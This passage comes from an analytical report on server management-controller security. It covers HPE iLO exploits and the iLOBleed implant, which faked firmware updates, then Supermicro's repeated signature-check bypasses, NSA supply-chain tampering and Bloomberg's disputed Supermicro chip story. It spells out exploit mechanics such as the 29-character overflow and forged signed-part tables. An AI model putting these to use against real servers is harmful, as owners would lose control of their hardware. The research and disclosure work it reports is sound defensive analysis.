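But ASPEED's role in the server is growing. It now sells separate chips that check a server's firmware before it runs, including the AST1080, and chips that manage other parts of a rack. The firmware-checking chips could protect an owner against altered firmware. They would do much less for an owner who distrusts ASPEED, because the same company would have designed both the controller and the chip that checks it.

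### Other controller chips

Nuvoton, another Taiwanese company, is the most direct alternative to ASPEED. Liu (2026) reports in *Nuvoton expects BMC shipments to expand in 2027 as CSPs, startups join* that the company expects its controller business to grow faster in 2027 than in 2026, with new orders from cloud providers and start-ups. Moore ran much of the firmware for iDRAC10, Dell's newest controller, on an emulated board for Nuvoton's NPCM845, which suggests that iDRAC10 uses a Nuvoton chip.

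Choosing Nuvoton reduces a buyer's dependence on ASPEED but does less to reduce its dependence on Taiwan. Nuvoton owns a factory for six-inch wafers, an old size, but is designing its next controller for a much finer 12-nanometre process, so it will almost certainly need an outside foundry. 聯合新聞網's *新唐法說會／BMC搭上AI ASIC浪潮 已啟動漲價、營運回升添動能* reports that Nuvoton told investors in 2026 that foundry and packaging costs were rising. A shortage that hurt ASPEED could easily hurt Nuvoton too.

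There is also no good evidence that Nuvoton's chips are safer. Jeffery and colleagues said in 2019 that nobody had investigated other hardware for the same problem. Researchers study ASPEED's chips more because they are so common, and a rarer chip may have flaws that nobody has looked for.

HPE designs its own chip for iLO, so a flaw in ASPEED's silicon would not affect it, but the server's owner relies on HPE for the chip, the firmware, the signing key and the cloud service. HPE's design is no stricter about access to the host's memory. Moore describes reading and writing host memory through iLO as fully working, while his equivalent work on ASPEED chips was still incomplete.

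Huawei and H3C, two Chinese server makers, sell controllers under their own names. These may appeal to Chinese operators worried about foreign vendors, but another company may have designed the chips. Large Chinese companies also use Taiwanese controllers. Alibaba, for example, is an ASPEED customer.

Moore found that Huawei encrypts its older firmware with a key stored in a secure chip on the board, so he could not unpack the downloaded file. A newer Huawei package, openUBMC, did run in his emulator. If a monitored state chose the older Huawei controllers to keep foreign vendors out, a verifying state would find it very hard to examine their firmware without Huawei's help. The two sides might find a common ASPEED chip easier to accept, because each could buy its own copies and test them.

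## HPE's iLO and the iLOBleed implant

HPE's own iLO code had flaws as serious as ASPEED's Pantsdown, which did not affect iLO controllers. Researchers published several of these flaws between 2017 and 2021. In December 2021, an Iranian company reported that attackers had hidden an implant in iLO firmware and used it to wipe servers.

### The login flaw in iLO 4

HPE put iLO 4 in its ProLiant Gen8 and Gen9 servers. In February 2017, researchers from Airbus and the security company Synacktiv found a way to bypass its login. *Subverting your server through its BMC* (Périgaud, Gazet and Czarny, 2018) explains how the bypass worked.

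A browser's request for a web page includes a line labelled "Connection". iLO's web server copied the contents of this line into a 16-byte space without checking whether they fitted. Slightly further along in memory, a marker recorded whether the request came from the host or from the network. If the contents were 29 characters long, the last character overwrote that marker. iLO then treated the request as if it came from the host and opened several pages without a login, including the interface that management programs use.

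A longer line let the researchers run their own code on the controller. One of their test programs fetched the file where iLO stored its users' passwords unencrypted. The flaw, CVE-2017-12542, has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

Airbus reported the flaw to HPE on 27 February 2017. HPE fixed it in version 2.53 on 5 May but published no security bulletin until 24 August, so for more than three months customers had no particular reason to hurry to update. In September the researchers scanned the internet and found 3,604 iLO 4 controllers, of which about 15% had a fixed version. By January 2018 the share had risen to only about a third. HPE's silence may have kept some attackers from noticing the flaw, but it probably also led many owners to install the fix later than they otherwise would have.

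### Reading and writing the host's memory

Périgaud, Gazet and Czarny also wanted a way to get from iLO to the host without a noticeable restart. In *Riding the lightning* (2019), they estimate that their whole investigation of iLO took more than 200 days.

The researchers found a route from iLO to the host's memory in a feature for reporting hardware errors. The host stores records of these errors in its memory, and iLO reads them through a movable 16-megabyte window. When iLO writes part of a host memory address to a setting in its chip, the block of memory containing that address becomes readable and writable from iLO. HPE's code used the window to fetch error records, but the chip accepted other addresses too, so the researchers could move the window to reach the rest of the host's memory.

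They tried this on an up-to-date Linux host. They located the kernel, the core of the operating system, replaced functions it was not using with their own code, and changed the kernel to run that code. They could then send commands through iLO's web server without a password for the host, and the host carried them out with full privileges.

The researchers also connected iLO to PCILeech, a public tool for attacking a computer through its memory. Inserting code into a Linux kernel took 2 minutes and 38 seconds, and the tool read memory at between 1 and 6 megabytes per second. At those speeds, an attacker could copy an encryption key in less than a second, but a terabyte would take between two and twelve days. Stealing a large AI model would therefore require a long wait or a faster method than the one demonstrated.

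These tests used ordinary Linux and Windows installations, so they are weak evidence about how well a strict IOMMU would contain iLO.

### Recovering a NotPetya key

In 2019 the researchers used the same access to repair a server infected with NotPetya. This malware, which appeared in Ukraine in June 2017, restarts the computer, encrypts the index that records where files are on the disk, and displays a ransom demand. *Defeating NotPetya from your iLO4* (Czarny, Gazet and colleagues, 2019) showed that the encryption key was still in memory while the demand was on the screen, because NotPetya's final restart reloads the startup code without clearing the memory.

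Researchers infected a Windows 10 server with NotPetya and waited for the ransom screen. By then, Windows was no longer running and the owner could not start any program on the host. The researchers read the 32-byte key through altered iLO firmware. They then wrote a few instructions into NotPetya's code to copy the key to where its decryption routine looked for one. When they pressed Enter, NotPetya decrypted the disk's file index.

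This rescue works only on computers that start with an old-style BIOS, and it does not recover the individual files that NotPetya encrypts while Windows is still running. The owner also has to leave the server on, because memory loses its contents without power.

A thief could use the same ability against a healthy server with an encrypted disk. The host normally keeps the disk's key in memory while it runs, so a controller that can read the memory can copy the key.

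### Getting altered firmware past the checks

The attacks on memory did not by themselves make a permanent change to the controller. To make one, an attacker has to put altered firmware on its flash chip, and iLO 4 had several checks to prevent this. The running firmware verified HPE's signature on each update file. At startup, the bootloader (the first program to run) verified the kernel of iLO's operating system, and the kernel verified the remaining software, but nothing verified the bootloader itself.

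Périgaud and colleagues entered through the login flaw and bypassed the check on update files by sending their firmware directly to the iLO service that writes to the flash. They changed one instruction in the bootloader and another in the kernel so that both would accept altered software. The firmware then survived restarts, and they did not need HPE's signing key.

*Turning your BMC into a revolving door* (Périgaud, Gazet and Czarny, November 2018) described another flaw, CVE-2018-7078, in iLO's check on update files. An update file begins with lines of text that include the signature. iLO copied each line into a 1,024-byte buffer before verifying the signature, again without checking the length. An attacker could use an overlong line to take over the program that checked update files.

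An attacker could deliver such a file from the host as well as through iLO's website. The link between the host and iLO supported more than 100 commands and by default required no password. One command created an administrator account, and another revealed the factory administrator password. The attack from the host worked even if the owner had disabled iLO. HPE learned of the flaw on 12 May 2018 and released fixes for iLO 4 on 30 May and iLO 5 on 26 June.

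Until then, an operator could have loaded its own firmware this way, much as with Pantsdown.

The researchers also wrote a program to detect altered firmware by reading the flash through the login flaw and comparing the contents with genuine versions. They warned that the check was only "best effort", because altered firmware could intercept the request and return clean data.

### What Amnpardaz found

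Amnpardaz, a security company in Tehran, published its report on iLOBleed on 28 December 2021. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021), the company had investigated several incidents since 2020 in which attackers hid in the iLO controllers of Iranian organisations. The attackers had added a malicious module, disguised as one of HPE's, to the iLO 4 firmware. The Hacker News' *HP Rootkit Data Wiping Attacks* (2021) reports that they had also altered several original modules.

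The implant blocked firmware updates, which would otherwise have overwritten it. When an administrator tried to install one, iLO displayed the usual messages and added matching entries to its log. It also showed the new version number in its web interface and elsewhere, while the old, infected firmware stayed in place.

The attackers made one visible mistake by keeping iLO's old login page, which HPE had since redesigned. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* reproduces Amnpardaz's example of an infected controller that reported version 2.55 but displayed the login page of version 2.30. The old page was blue and the new one black and white, so an administrator who knew about the change could spot an infection from a browser.

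Amnpardaz warned that the attackers could correct this mismatch by copying the new login page. So although an old page under a new version number is strong evidence of an infection, a matching page does little to show that a controller is clean.

The iLOBleed case shows that implants used outside a laboratory can make a controller report false information about itself. The infected firmware produced the version number, the log and the message that the update had succeeded, so all three could be consistent and still be false. Software that collected version numbers from a thousand servers would have recorded the false ones too. A verifying state could not rely on version numbers collected this way as proof that a cluster's controllers were up to date.

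When Amnpardaz found the implant, the attackers were using it to wipe the servers' disks repeatedly, at intervals, so an administrator who reinstalled the operating system could lose everything again. Amnpardaz thought the attackers were trying to hide their tracks and called it a blunder to use such an expensive tool for something so noticeable. However, one wipe would probably have destroyed the evidence on the disks, so the repetition fits better with an attempt to keep the victims from recovering.

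Amnpardaz also said that the implant could carry out any command the attackers sent. That is plausible, given what the earlier researchers had done with iLO 4, but the public accounts describe only wiping.

### What nobody outside knows

Amnpardaz did not name the attackers. It argued that they were an advanced persistent threat, a skilled group that usually works for a state, because of the operation's cost. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* mentions that people suspect the United States and Israel of earlier cyberattacks on Iran. Both countries might have had a motive, but no public evidence connects either to iLOBleed.

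The number of victims is also unknown. Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security* says that Amnpardaz had seen the implant only in Iran. The attackers may have had only Iranian targets, but Amnpardaz is an Iranian company and would find most of its cases there anyway, and very few companies anywhere were examining controller firmware.

The two main theories are that the attackers exploited an old iLO flaw over the network, or that they first broke into the host and reached iLO from there. Amnpardaz stressed that the second method works even if the owner unplugs iLO's network cable.

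Almost everything public about the attacks comes from Amnpardaz. News sites repeated its report, and the company has a commercial interest, since Padvish's *What is iLO?* advertises its service for finding and removing iLO malware. However, Amnpardaz published fingerprints of infected and genuine firmware and released its scanning program as open source, so other researchers had something to test. The earlier work on iLO 4 had also shown that such an implant was feasible, and HPE did not dispute the discovery. The implant probably existed, but it is less certain how widely anyone used it.

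### HPE's reply and Amnpardaz's answer

In an advisory published on 6 January, HPE (2022) said that the vulnerability behind iLOBleed was the login flaw it had patched in 2017, that iLO 2, 3 and 5 were not affected, and that owners of iLO 4 should install the update.

An Amnpardaz employee objected eight days later in a thread on HPE's customer forum, *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022). The employee wrote that an implant already on a controller would fake the update, and that on a clean, up-to-date controller an attacker could load older firmware with a known flaw, add the implant and then make the firmware look current. The employee also claimed that Amnpardaz had seen attacks affect the firmware of fully patched servers from Gen7 to Gen10, although it had found the lasting implant only on Gen8 and Gen9.

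HPE had fixed the 2017 flaw, as it said, but its advice could protect only a controller that was not already infected. The objection about older versions is also sound for iLO 4, because Périgaud and colleagues had found in 2018 that it set no minimum version for updates. The claim about fully patched Gen10 servers is harder to accept, because the employee gave no details of what had happened to them.

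HPE's statement also sounds more certain about how the attackers got in than the public evidence justifies. The login flaw is a likely candidate, but the attackers could also have used the 2018 update flaw from the host. Eclypsium refers owners to that flaw as well.

Other organisations gave advice similar to HPE's. DIVD, a group of Dutch volunteers who warn owners about vulnerable systems, opened a case on iLOBleed. Hulshof's *DIVD-2021-00039* recommended installing the latest official firmware, version 2.79. An owner who did this on an infected server might have seen "2.79" on the screen and concluded that the problem was fixed.

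Owners had few ways to check iLO's firmware for the implant. HPE did not let customers read the firmware directly, so Amnpardaz's scanner read it by exploiting known flaws in older versions. Critical Insight advised against running the scanner because it might void the warranty, and suggested asking HPE's support staff for help. The only other option was to extract the flash chip's contents with separate equipment.

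After the iLOBleed report, Eclypsium found 7,799 iLO controllers on the public internet, including 5,126 with iLO 4 and 2,322 with iLO 3. iLO 3, 4 and 5 are different chips in different generations of servers, so these totals mainly reflect how many old servers were still in use. They are weak evidence for Eclypsium's view that owners rarely update controller firmware. At least 44 of the controllers showed signs of ransomware on their login pages, which is better evidence that leaving them exposed was dangerous.

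Nothing in the iLOBleed case suggests that HPE misused its own access to customers' controllers. The attackers did not need HPE's signing key or its help, because an outsider who could write to iLO 4's flash could remove the signature checks. The case is evidence of what firmware on a controller can do and of how poorly HPE protected iLO 4 against outsiders.

### The silicon root of trust in iLO 5

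HPE released iLO 5 in mid-2017 with its Gen10 servers and gave it what the company calls a silicon root of trust. Permanent code in the controller's chip verifies the first bootloader, which verifies a second one. The second bootloader relies on the first to verify the kernel, and the kernel verifies the applications, such as the web server. If someone alters the first bootloader on the flash, as the researchers did on iLO 4, the chip should not run it.

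Périgaud and colleagues bought one of the cheaper Gen10 servers for about $1,500 to test this. They found a mistake in the kernel, at the last step of the chain. They did not break the permanent code or the first two bootloaders.

Each piece of iLO 5 software comes with space for two signatures and two numbers that tell the controller which public keys to use. HPE's signature does not cover these two numbers, so anyone can change them. In a normal check, the kernel uses the public key to turn the signature back into a hash and compares it with the hash of the software. In symbols, where P is the operation with the public key, S is the signature and M is the software, the kernel should check that

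P(S) = hash(M).

However, if both numbers pointed to keys that the kernel did not recognise, it skipped the operation P but continued as if it had succeeded. It then checked only that

S = hash(M).

An attacker can calculate the hash of any software and write it into the signature field, so this check gave no protection. The researchers added a backdoor to iLO's applications, filled in the matching hash and used the update flaw CVE-2018-7078 to install the modified software.

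The mistake is recorded as CVE-2018-7113, which Gazet and colleagues list as a bypass of iLO 5's secure boot. The researchers' public toolkit, Airbus Seclab's *ilo4_toolbox*, includes a demonstration. HPE could fix the mistake with an ordinary update because the kernel is stored in flash, whereas a mistake in the chip's permanent code would have been much harder to fix.

But an attacker who can load the old kernel, which has a genuine HPE signature, brings back the mistake. iLO 5 has a setting that blocks older versions, but according to Amnpardaz it was off by default in January 2022. Downgrade tests by Gazet and colleagues also suggest that the protection varied between models.

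A root of trust also doesn't stop attackers from exploiting flaws in genuine, running firmware. Nicolas Iooss of ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, found a flaw in iLO's remote command service that let someone with an administrator account run their own code. Périgaud and colleagues note that it affected iLO 5 as well as iLO 3 and 4. An attacker who uses such a flaw without changing the flash should lose access when the controller restarts, though it may not restart for months.

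### iLO 5 and iLO 6 in 2026

iLO 6, the controller in HPE's Gen11 servers, also has a silicon root of trust. Moore included iLO 5 and iLO 6 in his 2026 study, and his success in reaching host memory through iLO suggests that HPE had not removed this power in the eight years since the first demonstration. An attacker still has to run code on the controller to use it, and the root of trust makes it harder to keep that code there permanently.

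An owner mainly worried about outsiders has good reason to prefer iLO 5 or iLO 6 to iLO 4, provided they install fixes and block downgrades. They should also restrict who has full control of the host, though this would not stop the operator.

The newer controllers offer much less protection to an owner who distrusts HPE, because firmware signed by HPE could use the hardware that fetches error records to read other parts of the host's memory. HPE encrypts iLO 5 updates, which would make such code harder to find.

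## Supermicro's three attempts to repair its firmware signature check

Supermicro needed a year and three rounds of updates to fix a mistake in its firmware signature check, while HPE fixed the one in iLO 5 with a single update. Supermicro's first two repairs blocked particular ways of exploiting the mistake but didn't correct it. Binarly, an American company that sells tools for finding flaws in firmware, bypassed both and then examined the third.

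### How the controller checks an update

Supermicro's *Security Features Descriptions* says that signed firmware "guarantees" that nobody has modified or corrupted an update. According to the company's *Secure Firmware with Cryptographic Signing*, its servers from the 12th generation onwards check the signature themselves during installation. Customers could choose whether to turn signing on for systems already in use.

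An update file, or image, has several parts, including a bootloader, a kernel and the files for programs such as the web server. The signature covers most parts but not all, probably because some hold settings that differ from one server to the next. The image therefore includes a list that gives the position and size of each part and, on some boards, whether the signature covers it.

Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, describes how the controller uses this list. It takes Supermicro's public key from its own flash and the signature from the new image. It then reads the list, joins the signed parts end to end and hashes the result. It uses the public key to check the signature against that hash and installs the image if they match.

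The list comes from the image that the controller is checking, so whoever makes the image can write the list. A toy image with three parts is enough to show the problem:

| Place in the image | Genuine image | Altered image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List: "the signed parts are in places 1, 2 and 3" | False list: "the signed parts are in places 4, 2 and 5" |
| 2 | Bootloader | Bootloader |
| 3 | Kernel | Attacker's kernel |
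| 4 | Empty | Genuine list |
| 5 | Empty | Genuine kernel |

With the genuine image, the controller checks that

P(S) = hash(list + bootloader + kernel),

where P and S have the same meaning as for iLO 5 and the plus signs mean joining the parts end to end. With the altered image, the false list directs the controller to the genuine list, the bootloader and the genuine kernel, in the same order. The hash is the same, so Supermicro's original signature still matches. But the controller starts the kernel in place 3, which the attacker wrote.

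In HPE's case, the kernel skipped part of the calculation, whereas Supermicro's program did all of it correctly but on data that the attacker had chosen. Stronger cryptography would not have helped, and the attacker did not need Supermicro's signing key. In *Signed and Dangerous*, Matrosov and Pagani therefore treat attacks that exploit errors in the checking program separately from attacks that use leaked keys.

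At least one Supermicro board, the X12STL-F, did not have this weakness. Binarly's *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025) reports that Supermicro used several different checking programs across its products. The X12STL-F's program itself contained the positions of the signed parts, so a firmware image could not change them. Supermicro already had this method when it began repairing the other boards.

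### Three rounds of patches

Alexander Tereshkin of NVIDIA's security research team found the first flaw, CVE-2024-10237. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* of January 2025 describes it as a weakness in the "authentication design" and lists fixed firmware for each affected board. The same update fixed two other flaws, in which the program copied data from the image without checking its length. Binarly later searched its firmware collection and found hundreds of affected Supermicro products.

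The January fix restricted which positions a list could name and which parts it could mark as signed. It failed because the program still used the first list it found in the image, and Binarly could write a fake list that met the new restrictions.

Binarly had found this way around the repair by May 2025, and it became CVE-2025-7937. Binarly also found the original mistake in a different checking program on a newer board, the X13SEM-F, and that flaw became CVE-2025-6198. Supermicro released patches for both in September 2025 and explained in that month's *Vulnerability Disclosure* that a crafted image could redirect the program to a fake table in an unsigned region.

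The September repair required the list to be in its proper position and to include an entry for that position. It failed on the older type of board because the program never checked that the list it was reading was also the list in the hash. Supermicro had also removed the restrictions it added in January, so Binarly could again specify its own positions. On the X13SEM-F, the repair failed because a nominal entry for the list's position satisfied the new rule, while most of the genuine list was hashed from somewhere else.

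Binarly reported these two failures on 16 October 2025, and Supermicro confirmed them eight days later. CVE-2025-12006 covers the older type of board, and CVE-2025-12007, which Binarly catalogues as BRLY-2025-024, covers the newer. Supermicro published both in January 2026, with patches. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure* for that month lists more than 100 boards and modules.

Ivanov (2026) examined the January 2026 patches on one board of each type in *Have you patched?* and concluded that they work. On the older type, the list that the program reads must now be the one that the signature covers, so an attacker who changes the list also changes the hash, and the signature no longer matches. On the X13SEM-F, Supermicro restricted the permitted positions so tightly that an attacker cannot rearrange the important parts.

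Supermicro's engineers probably worked from the example images Binarly sent them and added rules to reject those images. This would explain why each repair stopped the previous attack but not a slightly different one. The rule that finally worked on the older boards is short, and it would have stopped the first attack too.

### Why the root of trust did not stop every image

Even if a faulty update check accepts altered firmware, a root of trust should keep it from starting. Ivanov tested this on the X13SEM-F, which has a root of trust according to Supermicro's documentation. He installed an image with a small change to the kernel, and the controller ran it. At startup, the board checked only the bootloader, so the altered kernel could stay on the controller through every restart. Binarly's second attack on this board, CVE-2025-12007, had the same result whether or not the root of trust was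 on.

Some of Binarly's other images replaced the bootloader, and a working root of trust should stop those. But a buyer cannot assume that it is on. Supermicro had not turned it on for the X12STL-F, the board with the sound update check, although the board's AST2600 chip supports it. Binarly could therefore run its own firmware on that board after rewriting the flash with separate equipment.

How much the startup check covers also varies between boards. Binarly's *Repeatable Failures* (2024) describes firmware for another Supermicro board, the R12SPD-R, in which the bootloader did check the kernel and the remaining files. "Root of trust" on a specification sheet could therefore mean a check of nearly everything, a check of the bootloader alone, or a chip feature that nobody has enabled.

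### Who could use the flaws

An attacker needed administrator access to the controller's web page or the host's operating system. Supermicro rates the four later flaws at 7.2 out of 10, below the 9.8 of HPE's 2017 login flaw, because exploiting them requires an administrator account. An attacker without one could still try to trick an administrator into installing the altered image.

Administrator access may be easier to get than the rating implies. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) estimates that eight GPUs could try every possible Supermicro factory password in an hour. According to Network World, Supermicro had earlier added a fixed password to stop controllers from giving out password checksums, but Moore's 2026 research showed that this password could itself be used to bypass the login.

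Supermicro said in each bulletin that it knew of no malicious use of the flaws. CISA also recorded no exploitation when it assessed CVE-2025-7937 in September 2025 and CVE-2025-12006 in January 2026. However, GCVE's *CVE-2025-7937* (2025), a page in a public vulnerability database, includes a notice from the service KEVIntel that marks the flaw as exploited, with 70% confidence. The notice gives no victim or incident and is dated 25 September, the day after Binarly published its account of the flaw, so it may reflect Binarly's demonstration rather than a real attack.

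The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, since few owners examine their controllers' firmware. Binarly published its example images, which help researchers test a board but could also help attackers.

Before Supermicro's repairs, the operator of an affected board could also use administrator access to load its own firmware through the ordinary update process. A monitored state that wanted to keep this ability could leave the old firmware in place, or install its own firmware first and have it report the new version number, as iLOBleed did. Some of the affected boards are for AI work, such as the H13DSG-OM, which Supermicro pairs with AMD's MI300X accelerators. That board appears in both the September 2025 and January 2026 bulletins.

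### The unchanged signing keys

Ivanov considers the flaws fixed but has two reservations about the January 2026 patches. The first is that Supermicro still signs firmware for both boards he examined with the same keys as before.

Key rotation means replacing a signing key and making devices reject the old one. There is no sign that anyone has stolen Supermicro's keys, and an attacker did not need them to exploit any of the five flaws. Rotation would still help against downgrades, because controllers would then reject every flawed release signed with the old key.

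Before January 2026, the X13SEM-F accepted old releases. Ivanov downgraded one from version 01.04.15 to 01.02.33, although Supermicro advertises rollback prevention as part of its root of trust. The new patches stop such downgrades on both boards, but only because the old images have their kernels in positions that the new rules forbid. Matrosov and Pagani (2026) warn in *Broken Trust* that downgrades may become possible again. Releases since January 2026 presumably follow the new layout, so if one turns out to have a flaw, the position rule will not stop someone from installing it over newer firmware. A new signing key or a minimum version number enforced by the hardware would prevent downgrades more reliably.

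Rotating keys is awkward for the manufacturer because the controller checks each update with a public key from the firmware it is already running. Supermicro would first have to issue a release that is signed with the old key and contains the new one, and every server would have to install that release before any later one. Keys for the startup check may be even harder to replace, because the chip can hold them in memory that the manufacturer can write only once. These difficulties may explain why Supermicro kept its keys, but the company does not discuss the matter in its bulletin.

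In an earlier dispute over Supermicro's keys, Binarly reported in September 2024 that some of the company's firmware accepted a test key whose certificate bore the words "DO NOT TRUST". The certificate was valid for almost 50 years, compared with 15 for the production key. Binarly also found several firmware images whose first bootloader was signed with the test key.

Supermicro replied that this was not a security problem. It said it strictly controlled access to the test key, and the controller had to verify the whole image with the production key before using the test key on any part. But that check of the whole image did not work, and Supermicro patched the first flaw in it four months later. An attacker would still have needed the secret half of the test key, which Binarly agrees had not leaked, so the reply was not wrong about the immediate danger.

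### The check that moved

Ivanov's second reservation applies only to the X13SEM-F. Its signature check used to run in OP-TEE, a small operating system separate from the controller's main Linux system and better protected. Supermicro put the new rules in an ordinary Linux program library instead. An attacker who already has full control of that Linux system could alter the library and skip the new rules. Ivanov could see no reason for the change.

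This matters if an attacker can get full control of the controller's Linux system without first installing altered firmware. An administrator account on the controller's web page does not normally give that much control, because the page offers only the functions Supermicro built in. A separate flaw can turn administrator access into full control, and Supermicro disclosed one such flaw in June 2026.

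GCVE's *CVE-2026-3820* (2026) describes that flaw as a command injection in the controller's email service. An administrator can type specially chosen characters into the email settings, and the controller then runs them as commands. The security team at CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, found the flaw. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* says the possible effects include "permanent compromise of the controller".

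The X13SEM-F is not on the list of boards with the email flaw, but many boards that are also needed the January patch for CVE-2025-12007. If Supermicro moved the check on those boards too, an administrator might use the email flaw to take over the Linux system, switch off the new rules and install altered firmware. Nobody has publicly demonstrated this combination. Supermicro has released firmware that fixes the email flaw, so owners who installed the January patch and then stopped updating have the most reason to worry.

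Another flaw followed in July. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3821* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes how an authorised user could run code on the controller through a text-based command service on two newer boards. The relocated check now depends on administrators never gaining full control of the controller's Linux system, and the two cases make that a risky assumption.

### Relying on a claim that only genuine firmware will run

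Supermicro's mistakes look like ordinary programming errors, and no public evidence links them to Bloomberg's allegations about the company, which Supermicro (2021) denies. Other manufacturers may have similar errors that nobody has looked for. Binarly sells a product that detects such flaws, so it has an interest in publicising them, but Supermicro confirmed its findings each time.

Supermicro's claim was partly true throughout, because the company signed its firmware with a strong key and its controllers checked the signature. A buyer who asked whether a server had signed firmware, or even a root of trust, would have received an accurate "yes" but learned little about whether altered firmware could run.

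The owner could usefully ask more specific questions, such as which parts of the firmware the controller checks at startup, whether it refuses old releases, and whether an administrator can interfere with the checking program. Supermicro could answer them for each board and firmware version, and an outside laboratory could test the answers by trying to install a harmless altered image. The laboratory would have to repeat the tests after each update, because an update can remove earlier protections, as the September 2025 patch did with protections that the January patch had added.

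Binarly and Supermicro both suggest that customers compare an update's hash with the one on Supermicro's website. This is a sensible precaution for an administrator who worries that someone has replaced the download, but it does not stop an intruder or operator from deliberately installing an altered image, because neither has any reason to compare the hashes.

A verifying state would be worse off than an ordinary buyer because it could not rely on the operator to install the patches or report the results honestly. It would need to read the flash of a sample of controllers with its own equipment and compare the contents with a genuine release. On boards like those Binarly studied, it should compare every part that can contain code, including any space the release leaves empty. It should not rely on rerunning Supermicro's signature check on the copy, because the altered images would have passed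 the flawed versions of that check.

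## Allegations that states tampered with server boards and updates

A state can tamper with a server before its owner starts using it, while a factory is building it or a carrier is delivering it, or it can put malicious code on the website where the server will later fetch its updates. These are supply-chain attacks. The US National Security Agency (NSA) described its own interception of servers and routers in a secret article that later leaked. Bloomberg published a better-known allegation, from anonymous sources, that Chinese agents added chips to Supermicro's boards. Its picture of the chip was an artist's impression.

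### Dell and HP servers in the NSA's catalogue

On 30 December 2013 the German magazine Der Spiegel published 49 pages from a classified NSA catalogue of spying tools. The catalogue dated from 2008 and 2009 and served the agency's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations.

In *DEITYBOUNCE*, the American security expert Bruce Schneier (2014) reprinted the NSA's entry for a tool that altered the BIOS on four models of Dell PowerEdge server. The altered BIOS could put spying software into Windows when the server started. An agent could install the tool over a network or with a USB stick, and the USB method needed no technical skill, according to the entry. The NSA listed the tool's status as "Released / Deployed".

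The tool for HP's ProLiant DL380 G5 server was more elaborate. According to the entry in *IRONCHEF* (Schneier, 2014), the NSA would intercept the server on its way to the customer, alter its BIOS and add a small radio device to the board. If the owner later removed the agency's spying software, the NSA could use the radio link to find out why and reinstall it. The entry listed the tool's status as "Ready for Immediate Delivery", which is evidence that the NSA had the tool but not that it used it.

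A third tool, GODSURGE, plugged into a debugging port on Dell servers. The Register (2013) reported that the NSA built such devices from common parts so that nobody could trace them to the agency.

These entries describe attacks on the host, and none names the management controller as its target. The HP tool may still have involved the controller. Its radio device used the board's I2C link, a simple connection for parts such as temperature sensors. A reader of Schneier's blog recalled that iLO manages this link on ProLiant servers, and another, who had a DL380 G5, could not find the link from the host's operating system. Their comments make a route through iLO plausible, but the catalogue has too little detail to confirm it.

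The entries also don't list any victims or the number of altered servers. Infosec Institute's *A Close Look at the NSA Monitor Catalog* found no indication that the manufacturers helped the NSA or knew about the tools. Dell said that it did not work with any government to compromise its products. Another reader objected that this wording did not rule out Dell giving the NSA source code or designs. That is true, but the NSA could have managed without them by buying the servers and studying them, as the researchers from Airbus and Synacktiv later did with HPE's.

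### Interception in transit

The NSA's description of how it intercepted equipment is better evidence than the catalogue because it covers operations that had already taken place. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of Hardest Targets* (2010), an article for the agency's staff, reports that NSA employees redirected shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, installed implants, repacked the equipment and sent it on to the buyer. Photographs show people opening a package and loading an implant.

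In one case the equipment was going to the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment's internet backbone. Several months later the implant connected to the NSA. The agency's hackers then discovered that Syria's mobile phone network used the same backbone, and they began collecting records of who called whom and where the callers were.

The public can be fairly sure that the NSA tampered with equipment in transit. An internal newsletter may exaggerate a success, but the agency had little reason to invent the whole practice for its own employees. In its reply to Der Spiegel, included in *Inside TAO Documents Reveal Top NSA Hacking Unit*, the NSA praised the hacking unit as "a unique national asset" and declined to discuss specific allegations. The article does not identify the altered parts, so the public cannot tell whether any of this tampering put an implant in a management controller.

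The evidence about other countries is thinner. According to The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, which draws on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, French intelligence supplied computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services from 2002 and could read everything on them by 2004. American officials heard this from a source with only "indirect access". They also believed that Germany's foreign intelligence service had set up companies to gain access to computer components, but the documents name no target.

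The US intelligence agencies concluded in 2009 that China was "probably" carrying out supply-chain operations, and admitted that they could not reliably detect them. A 2012 page in their internal encyclopedia listed some BIOS versions from AMI and another company as "currently compromised". The Intercept points out that this might mean only that American spies knew of flaws in those versions.

### Bloomberg's 2018 report

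In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that agents of China's People's Liberation Army had added chips to Supermicro motherboards during manufacture in China. Bloomberg did not accuse Supermicro of taking part. The chips were supposedly about the size of a grain of rice and connected to the baseboard management controller. One source said some were thin enough to fit between the layers of a circuit board. Nearly 30 companies had allegedly received affected boards, including Apple, whose staff had supposedly found the chips in 2015. Amazon had supposedly learned of them when it had some servers tested.

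Bloomberg based its story on 17 anonymous sources, six of them current or former senior national security officials. It stood by the story and said its reporting had taken more than a year and over 100 interviews.

All three companies denied Bloomberg's report on the day of publication. Apple (2018) said it had investigated each time Bloomberg contacted it over the previous year and had found "absolutely no evidence" for the claims. Amazon's head of information security called the report untrue (Fortune, 2018). Supermicro (2018) said it had never found a malicious chip and no customer had told it of one. China also denied the allegations and called them attempts to discredit the country and its companies, according to Prucková's *SuperMicro supply chain breach (since 2010)*.

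These companies had an interest in denying the story, but Apple and Amazon denied specific events inside their own businesses, which they were in a position to know about. If the story were true, a vague statement about taking security seriously would have been safer, since investors can sue a listed company that misleads them.

The US Department of Homeland Security said it had "no reason to doubt" the companies' statements "at this time", and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took the same position. Neither agency claimed to have examined any boards. Some coverage overstated the department's position. Dark Reading's *Bloomberg Hardware Hacking Story Faces Fierce Backlash From Apple & DHS* reported that it had "flatly denied" the story. The US Director of National Intelligence later said he had seen no evidence of the attack. His remark is stronger evidence than the two agencies'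 statements because he oversees agencies that would probably have known about an investigation of this size.

According to The Intercept, two people Bloomberg had quoted by name also publicly questioned the story's conclusions. The journalist Brian Krebs (2018) noted the day after publication that no other account corroborated the story, and iMore's *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?* (2018) noted in December that no major American newspaper had corroborated it.

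### What the outside audit could prove

Supermicro hired an outside investigations firm, which examined current and older boards and found no malicious hardware. The company told customers the result on 11 December 2018.

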